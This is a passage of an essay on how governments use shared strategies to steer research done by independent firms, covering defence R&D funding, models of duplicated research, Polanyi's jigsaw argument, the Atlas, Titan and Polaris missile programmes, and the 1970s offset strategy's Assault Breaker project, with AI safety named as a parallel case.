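# Using a shared strategy to coordinate research by independent firms, in defence and AI safety

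## Who chooses the research when many firms do it

Governments often want research that no single organisation can do, and many of the people able to do it work for independent firms and institutes. A government can hire one of these organisations, known in defence as a contractor, and tell it what to study. It can also publish a guiding strategy that states which problems matter most, and hope that contractors choose projects that serve it. The United States has tried both approaches in defence since the 1950s, as well as several mixtures of them. The question of who chooses the research now also arises in AI safety, a field that aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, or to measure that risk. Rival companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes all do this research, and nobody has authority over all of them.

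A research portfolio is the whole set of projects under way towards a goal, whoever runs them. It can be poor even when every project in it is good. For example, ten teams may be chasing one promising idea while nobody tries the next best, or the finished parts may not work together. How much a published strategy can help depends on who picks the projects, which depends largely on who funds them and how.

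### Three ways of paying for defence research

In GAO's *Defense Science and Technology* (2020), auditors at the Government Accountability Office, which works for the US Congress, describe three arrangements.

In contracted research, the Pentagon writes the objectives into a contract and pays for the work from its research budget. This is its main way of getting new technology from outside. The government chooses the question, and the firm has some freedom in how it does the work.

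In contractor-chosen research (officially "independent research and development"), the firm itself picks the project, pays for it, and then recovers part of the cost as overhead on its government contracts, as it does with its legal costs. Raytheon developed the gallium nitride circuits used in its newer radars this way. The Pentagon reimburses about $4 billion to $5 billion of such spending a year, and the law protects the firm's freedom to choose its projects.

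A firm pays for company-funded research out of its own capital and has to earn the money back through higher profits. Most of the defence companies that do this research also have commercial divisions. The government has no say in what they study.

A guiding strategy matters most for research that contractors choose themselves. Research done under contract already has set objectives, and a company with plenty of commercial customers can ignore what the Pentagon wants. But the Pentagon is often a defence firm's main or only customer. As GAO observed, such a firm has good reason to study whatever it thinks the Pentagon will buy, so even without orders it looks to the Pentagon for information about what that might be.

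### How much a strategy fixes

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described the current American guiding strategy in testimony to a House subcommittee, *On Science and Technology Posture* (2026). The strategy consists of six "critical technology areas": applied AI, biomanufacturing, logistics under attack, quantum technology and battlefield information, directed energy (lasers and high-power microwaves), and hypersonic weapons. Michael had inherited a list of fourteen, and argued that its length "made true prioritization impossible" and confused industry. Firms can learn from the new list that lasers are a priority, but not which laser to build.

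An overall concept goes further by describing how the finished parts will work together, so people can work out what research they need. In layered air and missile defence, for example, several kinds of weapon each deal with part of an attack. Michael includes lasers and microwaves because each shot costs little, which matters against large numbers of cheap drones. Anyone who accepts this concept can infer that lasers must be cheap to fire, that the army needs many of them, and that they must somehow share targets with the missile batteries beside them.

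A detailed specification for the same laser would state the power of the beam, the weight of the unit and the format in which it receives radar data. The firm would then choose only how to engineer it. The planner would have to be right about far more than someone who only announces that lasers matter, because even if lasers do matter, one built to the wrong specification could be useless.

The same document can also be binding for some readers and only informative for others. Michael said the six areas "mandate" where money and talent go inside the Pentagon, and one senior official is responsible for each. For outside firms, the areas are what the same testimony calls a "demand signal".

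It helps to compare arrangements like these by what the strategy fixed, what the firms still chose, what made them follow it, and what corrected it when it was wrong. The Pentagon's list fixes only six headings, and firms choose nearly everything beneath them. They follow it, if they do, in the hope of sales. The list has tended to change when the official in charge changes. Michael's predecessor, Heidi Shyu, had expanded it from 11 areas to 14 in 2022, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Research Chief Tightens List of Top Technology Priorities*. McKenzie (2025), in *Department of Defense Narrows R&D Priorities List*, attributed the later cut to a wish to deliver applied technology faster. That wish may be sensible, but the cut reflects a change in leaders' preferences and does not show whether the eight dropped headings were mistakes.

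### Two firms and one prize

Firms usually know more about the technology than their customer does, so it is not obvious that the customer should try to influence what they research. A small example shows how either influencing their choices or leaving the decision to them can go wrong.

Suppose a customer offers a prize of 100 for solving a problem. Two firms compete for it, and they split it if both succeed. Approach A works with probability 0.4, and approach B works with probability 0.2, independently of A. If both firms choose the same approach, they succeed or fail together. Each firm can try only one approach, both approaches cost the same, and everybody knows the odds.

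If a firm's rival has chosen A, choosing A too gives the firm a 40% chance of half the prize, worth 20 on average. If it chooses B instead, it wins the full 100 when B works and A fails (probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12) and 50 when both work (probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08), worth 12 + 4 = 16 on average, so it chooses A. If the rival has chosen B, A is still the better choice, worth 36 rather than 10, so both firms choose A.

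| Choices | What each firm expects | Chance that anyone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Both on A | 20 and 20 | 40% |
| One on A, one on B | 36 (on A) and 16 (on B) | 52% |
| Both on B | 10 and 10 | 20% |

The customer does not care which firm solves the problem, and would much rather have a 52% chance of a solution than a 40% chance. But neither firm has made a mistake. A firm that moves from A to B lowers its own chance of winning by 4 percentage points and raises its rival's by 16, because the rival no longer has to share the win. The customer gains the difference of 12 points, and the firm that moved gets none of that gain.

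If the customer only published a strategy saying that B deserves more attention, neither firm would switch, because a firm that followed it would still lose 4. If the customer paid slightly more than 4 extra for working on B, only one firm would switch, because the other would then do best by staying on A. If B's chance were above 25%, the firms would divide between A and B without any strategy or extra payment.

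Now suppose the customer assigns the approaches and wrongly believes B is the better bet. Seeing no point in backing the worse approach, it sends both firms to B. The chance of success drops to 20%, half of what the firms would have managed on their own. If the customer had only required the firms to try different approaches, its error would have done no harm, because one firm on each approach gives a 52% chance of success whichever one the customer prefers. Requiring variety takes less knowledge than picking the better approach, but the customer still has to know that A and B are both worth trying and don't depend on the same hidden assumption.

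In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987), the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin proved a more general version of the part of this story about firms. In their model, two firms each pick a project from a line. The closer together the projects are, the more correlated their results are. Projects far from the middle are more unusual and cost more. Society uses only the better result, so it gains max(x₁, x₂) minus the costs, where x₁ and x₂ are the quality of the two results. The market pays the firm with the better result the full value of that result and pays the other firm nothing.

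The winning firm is paid more than it adds. When firm 1 wins, it collects x₁, but society would have had x₂ from the other firm anyway, so firm 1 has added only x₁ − x₂. Firms that work on similar things tend to finish close together, so this difference is small, but the winner still collects the full x₁. Under the paper's assumptions about how results are correlated, firms therefore choose projects that are too alike. Dasgupta and Maskin get the same answer when research simply succeeds or fails, the case closest to the example above. There they don't need to assume that the winner captures all the benefit to society, only that a firm that succeeds alone earns sufficiently more than one that succeeds alongside another.

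This does not make duplication bad in itself. "Parallelism need not imply waste", they write, because when nobody knows which project will succeed it is usually worth running several. They object to running several of the same kind. They call the conclusion tentative, and their model simplifies a good deal. It fixes the number of firms and assumes that each firm knows its rival's costs and prospects. In their other results, the same race also pushes firms to spend too much and, in many cases, to take too much risk.

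A later model, in *The Road Not Taken* (Letina, 2016), gives conditions under which a market duplicates approaches too much, too little or the right amount. In that model, tougher competition between products can even reduce duplication. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) examines the choice between problems instead of approaches, and finds that competition sends too many resources to the problems with the highest returns, which firms tackle too soon. If the most valuable problems are already crowded, a priority list that names them could make the crowding worse. So we can reasonably expect firms' research to be too similar where the winner takes nearly everything, but we should check whether it is elsewhere.

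### Paying for more than one approach

A customer that cannot tell which of two approaches is better can pay for both until it sees the results. Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, analysed this practice, called parallel development, for the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he concluded that the case for it is clearest when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

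Nelson's 1961 journal article contains a worked example about a fighter aircraft, which the economist F. M. Scherer later went through in detail. In the version in Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011), a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Testing then reveals whether the design is good and needs another $50 million and 20 months, or bad and needs another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good.

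With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million, and the expected time is 58 months. With two different prototypes, the chance that both are bad is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the expected cost falls to 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million and the expected time falls to 50.8 months. A third prototype raises the expected cost to about $91 million and cuts the expected time to about 46 months, which is worth it if the Air Force would pay $1 million to have the aircraft a month sooner.

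The saving depends entirely on the designs being different. If two firms built the same design, both prototypes would work or both would fail, so the second would add $10 million and save no time. This is the same problem as in the two-firm example, except that here the customer pays for the duplication.

Scherer objected that Nelson had compared parallel prototypes with a single prototype and had left out the option of trying designs one after another. Under this sequential plan, the developer builds one prototype, drops it for a second if it is bad, and drops the second for a third if that is bad too. The third is finished however it turns out. This plan costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but takes 65.7 months. On these figures, it beats two or three parallel prototypes only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. Parallel development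 is therefore useful mostly because it saves time, and a customer in no hurry may reasonably decide against it.

Pursuing several approaches at once also protects against experts who are sure of themselves too early. During the Second World War, as Scherer recounts, American officials initially backed five ways of making the material for an atomic bomb, at an expected $100 million or so each. The officials' ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the two favourites were gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge, so a planner could have followed good advice and funded only the centrifuge. Less than a year later the officials cancelled the centrifuge plant because the method had proved intractable. Gaseous diffusion produced material for the Hiroshima bomb in combination with electromagnetic separation, which had not been one of the favourites.

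### The jigsaw argument

Everything so far assumes that the customer at least knows what the approaches are. Michael Polanyi, the chemist turned philosopher, argued that no one at the centre of science could know even that.

Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, asks how a group of helpers could finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. Dividing the pieces among them and having each helper work alone would fail, because few of the pieces in any one pile would fit each other. Giving each helper a full set of copies would be little faster than one person working alone. The helpers have to work on one puzzle in sight of each other, so that when one places a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. A manager who directed them from the centre would reduce the group's ability to the manager's own.

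In Polanyi's view, each scientist reads what others have published and chooses a problem accordingly. No scientist can judge more than a small part of science, but each can judge the neighbouring specialities, and this overlap keeps standards roughly even from astronomy to medicine. He argued that an authority can "kill or mutilate" the advance of science but cannot shape it, because the important steps are unpredictable. As an example, he recalled a BBC broadcast in January 1945, a few months before the first atomic bomb exploded, on which neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for relativity.

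Polanyi could also cite a strategy that had failed. In 1945 the body that financed British universities asked the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, to list subjects that universities were neglecting. Polanyi sat on the chemistry committee and found its list vague and trivial. The Society eventually sent the universities seven main recommendations, which had almost no effect. At Manchester, where he was the professor of physical chemistry, Polanyi never heard about the chemists' call for a strong school of analytical chemistry.

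The episode proves less than Polanyi wanted. He had opposed the exercise from the start, and he tells the story as a critic. The recommendations also seem to have come with no money and no obligation, so the universities had little reason to act on them, and even a well-informed strategy could have failed in the same way.

Dasgupta and Maskin disagree with Polanyi more deeply about scientists' motives. Polanyi thought free choice by scientists was the most efficient organisation possible, and the helpers in his puzzle want it finished and don't mind who places each piece. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that scientists mind very much, because whoever is first gets the credit and so, in science too, nearly all the reward. They conclude that academics work on projects that are far too similar. Polanyi can still be right about knowledge even if they are right about motives. In the two-firm example,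 the firms know the odds and still crowd onto A, while the ignorant planner does worse than either firm.

Polanyi's jigsaw analogy fits firms less well than professors, because firms keep their results secret and others cannot see what they have found. Polanyi acknowledged that his argument had limits, writing that he had "merely set aside" the large amount of research in industrial and government laboratories. The great majority of defence research is done in such laboratories.

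In *A Guide to Not Killing or Mutilating Artificial Intelligence Research* (2019), Eric Lofgren, a specialist in defence purchasing, wrote that military AI would consist of many narrow applications, each with its own data, sensors and users. An application for flying an aircraft would contribute little to one for driving a truck. He argued that the people doing the projects were therefore the ones with the knowledge needed to choose between them, and that they would gain much of it only by trying. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had put a new central office in charge of selecting major AI projects, and officials had to start justifying most AI spending two or three years before Congress supplied the money.

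Lofgren's remedy was a single AI budget for each branch of the armed forces. Managers could move money between projects as results came in, without asking permission for each change, and overseers would check costs and test performance afterwards. The proposal is attractive partly because it makes clear who corrects mistakes and when. Someone would still have to decide centrally how much money goes to AI and how much to everything else. Replacing advance approval with later checks also works only if the tests are good and someone is willing to stop a project that fails them.

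Lofgren's premise that armed forces might never benefit from a single general AI application has held up poorly. Michael testified that, by May 2026, the Pentagon's platform for general-purpose language models had drawn more than 1.4 million users in five months. An Army corps had used it to write a full set of operations orders for an exercise in six weeks with nine writers, a job that used to take six to nine months. A central office can sensibly buy a tool like that for everyone. The complaint about the budget still holds and is, if anything, stronger, because a plan made three years ahead now misses more developments.

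A defender of strategies can reply to both men that a central body can name a problem without assigning solutions. Even Polanyi's helpers were working on a puzzle that somebody had picked for them. Michael describes a current example, the Lift Challenge run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Today's multirotor drones cannot carry much, so DARPA has asked for designs that lift several times their own weight. It lets the entrants decide how to do this and does not divide the work among them.

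This reply is good but incomplete. The US Air Force has since tested something close to it by comparing open research topics with specified ones. But the customer in the two-firm example had also named a problem and left the solution open, and both firms chose A. Choosing the problem takes knowledge too, and the Royal Society's committees struggled to produce a useful list even though they included some of the best scientists in Britain. The jigsaw comparison also hides a difficulty, since jigsaw pieces fit because somebody cut them from one picture. A missile's engine, guidance system and warhead, built by separate firms, will fit together only if someone has made sure of it, even if each firm has solved its own problem well. Officials use the term "technical direction" for the authority to tell several contractors how to design their parts so that the whole system works.

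## Ballistic missiles and central technical direction, 1954 to 1960

In the 1950s two American missile programmes used this kind of authority on a large scale. The Air Force's Atlas was meant to carry a nuclear warhead from the United States to the Soviet Union, and the Navy's Polaris was meant to reach its targets from a submerged submarine. Each missile needed engines, guidance systems and many other parts from separate firms.

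The aircraft firm Convair started work in 1946 on the long-range rocket that became Atlas. It lost its Air Force contract in 1948, continued some of the research with its own money and won a new contract in January 1951. According to Neufeld's (1990) official history of the missile programme, the goal was to carry an 8,000-pound atomic warhead 5,000 nautical miles and land half the shots within 1,500 feet of the target.

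Hydrogen bombs soon made that goal out of date. In 1953 scientists advising the Air Force, led by the mathematician John von Neumann, reported that hydrogen warheads would become light enough for a missile. A lighter warhead needs a smaller rocket, and a more powerful warhead can land further from its target and still destroy it. By the time Atlas flew, the Air Force expected an accuracy of one nautical mile, about four times looser than before. The Soviet Union had also tested a hydrogen device. In February 1954 a committee under von Neumann called for a much faster programme, and in May the Air Force made Atlas its top development priority.

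### Who gave the orders

General Bernard Schriever ran the programme as head of a new Air Force office called the Western Development Division. The Air Force would normally have made Convair the prime contractor, responsible for designing the whole missile and hiring other firms for the parts. Johnson (2002), in *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation, 1945–1965*, says Schriever refused because he thought Convair was keeping the guidance and electronics for itself despite having little experience of either. His scientific advisers also doubted that any aircraft firm knew enough physics. The Air Force lacked that knowledge too, and could not attract enough scientists on civil-service pay.

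Schriever therefore hired Ramo-Wooldridge, a company that two former Hughes Aircraft managers had started in 1953. According to a history compiled by the Secretary of the Air Force Management Study Committee (1960), Donald Quarles, a senior Pentagon official, had insisted on a clear choice about the company's role. It could be a small staff that advised the Air Force while an aircraft firm took responsibility for the system, or it could take that responsibility itself, with as many people as the job needed. Schriever made the company responsible for the system.

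Convair became one of several "associate contractors", each with its own Air Force contract. It built the airframe and assembled the missile. North American Aviation made the engines, and Lockheed built a rocket for testing nose cones. Air Force officers decided what the missile had to do and controlled the contracts. Ramo-Wooldridge worked out what each part had to do and checked the firms' designs, but the firms did the detailed engineering.

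### From the warhead to the engines

The nose cone, which had to protect the warhead from the heat of re-entry, shows how a decision about one part affected the others. Convair's design would have become so hot that no laboratory could test it. Ramo-Wooldridge, working with government nuclear scientists, found that a blunt nose would stay cooler and weigh about 3,500 pounds instead of 7,000.

The rest of the missile could then shrink too. Its planned weight fell from 460,000 pounds to 240,000, so each pound saved at the nose took about 63 pounds off the whole missile. Atlas now needed three engines instead of five. Convair could use these figures to work out the size of the tanks, and North American could work out the thrust it had to supply. A firm responsible only for engines would have had no reason to look for this saving in the nose cone.

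Johnson gives other examples of the company's usefulness, including a change of flight path that added 600 miles to the range of a second missile, Titan. The Air Force and Ramo-Wooldridge had reason to collect such successes, because they needed to justify the company's role to the aircraft industry. But the nose-cone figures are large enough to make a good case for having someone study the missile as a whole.

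Much of the remaining work concerned interfaces, the places where one firm's part meets another's. If one engineer raises a power supply from 5 volts to 7, for example, other engineers have to change the equipment that uses it. Ramo-Wooldridge held monthly meetings with the contractors and could issue "technical directives" that required them to make a change.

In practice, its engineers often preferred to persuade people, which was quicker but left no record in the contracts. When Air Force officials settled the bills, they found that firms had been building things that differed from the contract descriptions. Costs exceeded the money set aside for them. From February 1957, new procedures required cost estimates for technical directives.

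Schriever saved time by having people design the missile, factories, launch sites and training at the same time, an approach he called "concurrency". This made mistakes expensive, because a fault in one component could mean altering missiles already built, replacing factory tools and rebuilding part of a base.

### Flying it and fixing it

A missile flies only once, so the engineers could not discover its faults gradually, as they would with an aircraft. Ramo-Wooldridge calculated that Atlas should succeed in 90% of flights under ideal conditions if it was to work half the time in war. Each major subsystem could therefore fail only 2% to 3% of the time. For example, if a missile has five subsystems that each work 98% of the time and fail independently, all five work about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90).

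Nobody could afford enough flights to prove such rates, so engineers tested parts to destruction on the ground and fired engines with the missile tied down. The first missiles flown had only the airframe, engines and autopilot, and later ones added the other subsystems.

Atlas's engines failed on its first flight, on 11 June 1957, and again on its second. The first test series ended with three successes and five failures, and the next two series did about as well. Atlas D, the first version meant for service, succeeded in 68% of its tests. Johnson attributes five of its 13 failures to random faults in parts, four to mistakes by personnel, two to engine problems and two to design flaws.

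The Air Force was meanwhile telling Congress that its missiles were nearly 80% reliable. In April 1960 one of Schriever's deputies put the figure at 56%. That October, officers of Strategic Air Command, which operated the missiles and the nuclear bombers, told headquarters that the Atlases it had received over the past year had "zero probability" of being launched and hitting a target. The officers also asked for many more bombers, so they had a reason to make the missiles look bad. But an Atlas had exploded in March and a Titan exploded in December, each destroying its test facilities, which made the reliability problem hard to dismiss.

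One cause was that people altered missiles on the launch pad without recording the changes. After a failure, the drawings an engineer studied might not match the missile that had flown. The Air Force adopted a remedy from Boeing called configuration control. A board with members from every affected organisation had to approve each change, and its records linked the drawings to the actual hardware. Engineers proposing a change also had to say what it would cost and how long it would take. The Air Force began using the method on its Minuteman missile in autumn 1959, then extended it to Atlas.

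Atlas and Titan were more than 90% reliable as satellite launchers from the mid-1960s. Much of the improvement therefore came from testing and careful record-keeping after the Air Force had settled the overall concept.

### A second missile as insurance

Schriever planned for the possibility that some contractors would fail. For some subsystems the Air Force hired a second firm to develop an alternative, which also gave the first firm a reason to perform. In October 1954 he proposed a backup for the entire missile, and the Air Force Secretary approved it the following April. The Martin Company built this backup missile, called Titan.

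Titan was a useful backup because its design differed from that of Atlas. Atlas lit all its main engines on the ground, whereas Titan had two stages and had to light the second high in the atmosphere. When critics complained about the expense, the Air Force official Trevor Gardner gave the usual argument that parallel development insured against failure and saved time.

In 1956 the Air Force looked for cuts to a missile budget of $1.672 billion for the next fiscal year. As Neufeld recounts, Schriever argued that cancelling Titan would delay Atlas because the two programmes' subsystem tests were closely connected. The Air Force kept Titan, dropped forty planned Atlas missiles and reduced the request to $1.335 billion. Schriever's argument also suggests that Titan was a less complete backup for Atlas than it looked, since problems in shared tests could have delayed both missiles.

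Neither Atlas nor Titan failed outright, and by 1961 the government planned to deploy 13 squadrons of Atlas and 12 of Titan. Titan had begun as a backup but had become a second weapon, and the government had to pay for its separate factories and bases.

### A firm that directed its competitors

Ramo-Wooldridge saw other firms' designs, judged their work and knew what the Air Force might buy next. The aircraft companies feared it would use this knowledge to compete with them. In February 1955 the Air Force barred Ramo-Wooldridge from making hardware for the ballistic missiles unless a senior official approved.

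The ban did not end suspicion about Ramo-Wooldridge's motives, partly because the company had never intended to do only advisory work. Ramo (1999), in *NASA Oral History*, recalled that he and Dean Wooldridge had planned to sell commercial semiconductors and computers, until the Air Force called them in during the company's first week. They went on looking for manufacturing work elsewhere. The suspicion made technical direction harder, because Convair and other contractors refused to send the company some of the documents it was supposed to check.

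After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Air Force let Ramo-Wooldridge build hardware for nose-cone tests and then a Moon probe. A year later the company merged with Thompson Products, its main investor and a maker of missile components. The merged company, TRW, put the technical direction work into Space Technology Laboratories, a subsidiary with a separate board. At congressional hearings in early 1959, industry attacked this arrangement as well. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’* records the harshest view of Ramo-Wooldridge, that it was one more private contractor putting its stockholders before the government.

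TRW considered selling the subsidiary to the public, but the Air Force Secretary refused because any private owners would also want profits. Schriever at first opposed making it a nonprofit because he feared that its best people would leave. In 1960 the study committee proposed a compromise in which an adviser with privileged access would not compete for any of the work, and industry would eventually take over the detailed direction of individual projects.

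In June 1960 the Air Force created the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit company, to plan, evaluate proposals and monitor contractors. It took over the space programmes, while Space Technology Laboratories continued to direct the ballistic missiles to avoid disrupting them. A company without shareholders now did much of the work, but a nonprofit can also want to grow. Notes attached to the committee's report warned that only the Air Force could prevent this, by limiting the work it assigned. In the 2000s, the Army also tried using an integrator from industry, for its Future Combat Systems.

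### Polaris and the uses of a chart

The Navy set up its Special Projects Office in late 1955 to deploy ballistic missiles at sea. The office first worked with the Army on Jupiter, a liquid-fuelled missile, but liquid fuel is dangerous to handle on a ship, so it switched to a solid-fuelled missile, Polaris. *The Polaris System Development* (Sapolsky, 1972) describes Polaris as having to travel more than a thousand miles after launch from a submerged submarine.

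That concept left the contractors less freedom than they might have had with a land-based missile. The missile had to fit upright inside a hull, so its designers could not gain range simply by making it longer. A heavier guidance unit would leave less weight for fuel or the warhead. The launcher had to push the missile out through the water, and the navigators had to know where the submarine was, because an error in the starting position would make the missile land off target. Firms could choose how to solve these problems, but a firm that wanted more space or weight had to get it from another part of the system. In July 1960 the submarine *George Washington* successfully fired Polaris missiles from under water.

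Many people gave the credit to the office's scheduling method, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT). *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*, the paper that introduced it to researchers, describes a way to measure progress, test whether schedules were realistic and see how a proposed change would affect them. Planners drew the programme as a network of events, showing which had to come before others.

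They then collected three estimates of how long each step would take. Suppose a rocket motor will most likely take 6 months, but could take 4 if everything goes well or 14 if it goes badly. PERT counts the most likely estimate four times, so the expected time is (4 + 4 × 6 + 14) / 6 = 7 months. If the guidance unit is expected to take 5 months and a test flight needs both, the flight has to wait for the motor, and spending money to finish the guidance unit sooner would not make the flight happen earlier. A computer could find the slowest chain of steps, known as the critical path, in a much larger network.

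PERT is a sensible way to plan, but Sapolsky found that it had no direct part in the technical success of Polaris. He concluded that it served at least as much to protect the programme from outside interference as to manage it. Laufer (2014) quotes his account of looking for people who had used PERT, in which the Navy's representatives at the contractors' plants said that someone else must have used it. The charts and computers impressed the officials who controlled money and audits, and the office had encouraged the legend about PERT.

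Other evidence supports him. The Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task, Summary Report, Phase 1* (1958) dates the start of the PERT project to 27 January 1958, more than a year after the Navy had chosen a solid-fuelled missile. In PMI's *Some Reflections on PERT and Project Management*, a visitor who went to see whether the Air Force could use PERT remembers someone there saying that it wasn't very helpful for managing projects.

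The protection was probably still valuable, because contractors can only design to a fixed concept if outsiders don't keep changing it or cutting its budget. Schriever had something similar, a guarded control room with the programme's schedules on the walls, which he showed to visitors. Some historians have dismissed the room as theatre, but after interviewing Schriever's technical director, Johnson concluded that it also gave managers one agreed account of the work's progress.

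### Concept, money and authority

Convair had been working towards a long-range missile since 1946, but the idea alone had not been enough. Then, at almost the same time, lighter warheads made the missile more practical, the Soviet threat made it urgent, and in September 1955 President Eisenhower gave it the highest national priority. As Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Missile Program* observed, that priority secured money before anyone had shown the weapon would work. Without that money, Schriever could hardly have paid for duplicate contractors, a second missile and the mistakes that came with concurrency.

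He also gained unusual authority. New procedures in November 1955 cut the number of offices reviewing the programme from 42 to ten. The average wait for a contract to build industrial facilities fell from 251 days to 43 by 1958. The study committee thought the whole arrangement had worked "extremely well", although some of its members had helped to choose Ramo-Wooldridge. The committee too gave part of the credit to priority, funding and quick decisions, so we cannot tell from its praise how much technical direction achieved by itself.

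Air defence is a better comparison. In the same years, the Air Force was trying to connect radars, computers, fighters and anti-aircraft missiles in a network called SAGE. The firms building the fighters and missiles had little incentive to alter them to suit the network, and the Air Force could not give orders to the Army or the Navy. In 1957 it opened a coordinating office, whose chief reassured senior commanders, "We do not direct". The office could only recommend changes, and fitting everything together remained a problem.

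Air defence differed from Atlas in its lack of authority, but it was also harder to specify in advance, because its needs changed as operators learned to use the computers. Even so, the firms and services involved knew that their equipment was supposed to work together, and knowing this did not make them redesign it.

Schriever's arrangement could not simply have been copied for every important programme, because giving one programme top priority makes others wait. General Thomas Power, his superior, objected to creating a similar organisation for air defence because his command could not support four or five of them at once.

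Central direction also did not lead the Air Force to the best missile at the start. Lenfle and Loch (2010) argue in *Lost Roots* that the famous projects of the 1940s and 1950s began with goals that were not yet achievable, and found solutions partly by running trials in parallel. Colonel Edward Hall proposed the missile that replaced Atlas and Titan. He was a rocket expert who had joined Schriever on condition that Ramo-Wooldridge would have no authority over him or his contractors. In late 1957 he barged into the technical director's office to argue for solid fuel. A liquid-fuelled missile took hours or even days to prepare, but a solid-fuelled one could launch within seconds. Schriever took the proposal to Air Force headquarters and won approval for what became Minuteman. Its managers controlled design changes more strictly than the Atlas managers had, and delivered it on time and within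 budget.

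## Precision weapons and stealth in the offset strategy of the 1970s

By the early 1970s the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces roughly matched those of the United States, which weakened NATO's plan for defending Western Europe. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had larger ground forces there, and NATO had counted on short-range nuclear weapons to stop them. NATO's threat to use those weapons was harder to believe once the Soviet Union could respond with nuclear strikes on the United States.

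NATO had also counted on better aircraft. But in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, Israel lost more than 100 combat aircraft in 18 days against Soviet-made air defences. American pilots already knew how much effort it took to overcome such defences. When 16 fighters bombed a bridge in Hanoi in 1972, another 27 aircraft went along just to confuse or attack enemy radars.

American leaders did not think they could match the Warsaw Pact's numbers, so they tried to compensate with better technology. This "offset strategy" is usually associated with Harold Brown, who became Secretary of Defense in 1977, and William Perry, his head of research. In 1978 Perry told the Senate that American forces should be able to see every important target on the battlefield, hit any target they could see and destroy any target they could hit. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Perry on Precision Strike*, he recalled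 three components of the strategy: precision weapons, stealth aircraft to deliver them, and a reconnaissance system to find the targets.

These aims settled far fewer details than the specifications for Atlas had. Unlike most later Pentagon priority lists, they linked the parts together, since an accurate missile is of little use until a sensor finds the tanks. But they left open which service would own the sensor and which would own the missile.

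### From war scenarios to projects

Much of the work began before Brown and Perry took office. *Transformation and Transition*, a history that DARPA commissioned from the Institute for Defense Analyses, traces it to a planning programme that ran from 1973 to 1975 (Van Atta, Lippitz and colleagues, 2003, vol. 1). DARPA and the Defense Nuclear Agency jointly funded the programme. One panel worked through possible wars in Europe and Asia with real maps, actual targets and realistic timings. Other panels described the weapons that might change the outcome.

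A follow-up study under the analyst Joseph Braddock predicted in detail how the Warsaw Pact would attack. Braddock's team concluded that NATO could disrupt the attack with a few nuclear weapons for each army division, or with conventional weapons if they were accurate enough. Fred Wikner, another analyst, turned this finding into a list of five things to develop: an airborne radar that could see 300 kilometres into enemy territory, a shorter-range ground radar, a guided missile, small weapons that the missile would release to find tanks by themselves, and a system for combining intelligence from many sources.

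Robert Moore, who ran the DARPA office for tactical technology, built a proposal around all of these except the ground radar. He also drew on a briefing from Robert Whalen of the missile firm Martin Marietta, who suggested using the Patriot missile as the carrier. In 1976 a panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that most of the parts existed but nobody had tried to combine them. It strongly backed Moore's idea. Whalen and Braddock, who both sat on the panel, knew the subject well but were hardly independent judges of it. Martin Marietta later competed to build the missile.

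DARPA did not fund the proposal at first. Some of its staff objected that the project would mostly assemble existing technology and would take a large share of the agency's money. Robert Fossum, a new director, approved it in May 1978 under the name Assault Breaker. He worried that the system was "fragile", because it depended on many links that nobody had tried in combat. Congress initially withheld the money, and DARPA started the tests with its own funds.

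### Assault Breaker

Soviet planners expected to attack in waves, so that fresh divisions would arrive after the first ones had worn down the defenders. Assault Breaker was meant to destroy these follow-on forces while they were still on roads far behind the front. According to GAO's *Decisions to Be Made in Charting Future of DOD's Assault Breaker* (1981), the only non-nuclear way to attack them at the time was to send crewed aircraft through the air defences.

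The second volume of *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003) explains how the system would work. An aircraft well back from the front would find a moving column of tanks with its Pave Mover radar and pass the position to a ground centre, which would combine it with other intelligence and order a missile launch. The missile would steer itself at first, then receive corrections from the aircraft as the column moved. Above the tanks it would release submunitions, small weapons that would search the ground with heat sensors.

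The corrections mattered because tanks keep moving while a missile is prepared and in flight. A column travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 2.5 kilometres in five minutes, but one of the submunitions searched a strip at most about a kilometre wide.

DARPA hired at least two firms for each major part:

| Part | Competing firms | What reached the forces |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne radar | Hughes and Norden | JSTARS, a radar aircraft first used in the 1991 Gulf War while still in development |
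| Missile | Martin Marietta (based on Patriot) and LTV (based on Lance) | ATACMS, an Army missile first used in 1991, without anti-tank submunitions |
| Submunition | General Dynamics and Avco | An Air Force weapon based on Avco's design, in 1994 |

The two submunitions were different enough to be worth comparing. The General Dynamics weapon glided over the ground and flew into any tank it found. Avco's, called Skeet, fired a slug of metal at a tank from about 100 metres away. Weapons of Skeet's type cost a fifth to a tenth as much, but the gliding type could search about 50 times the area. The better choice therefore depended on how accurately the missile could deliver them, which nobody would know until they had tested the whole system.

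DARPA tested the components first, then larger combinations. In 1980 it abandoned a version of the gliding weapon with a millimetre-wave radar sensor after its free-fall tests failed. In the last test, at White Sands in New Mexico in December 1982, five General Dynamics submunitions each hit a different tank. The Skeets scored no hits in the final series.

That result was impressive, but the five tanks were standing still. According to the first volume of the history, Pave Mover guided the missile from the air, but according to the second, a radar on the ground stood in for it. The second account is probably right, since it gives the substitution as one reason the services were not convinced. If so, DARPA had still not shown the complete system finding a moving column from the air and hitting it. General Donald Keith, the Army's research chief, had also warned Congress that engineers would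 need to shrink the sensor and warhead to fit them inside a real missile.

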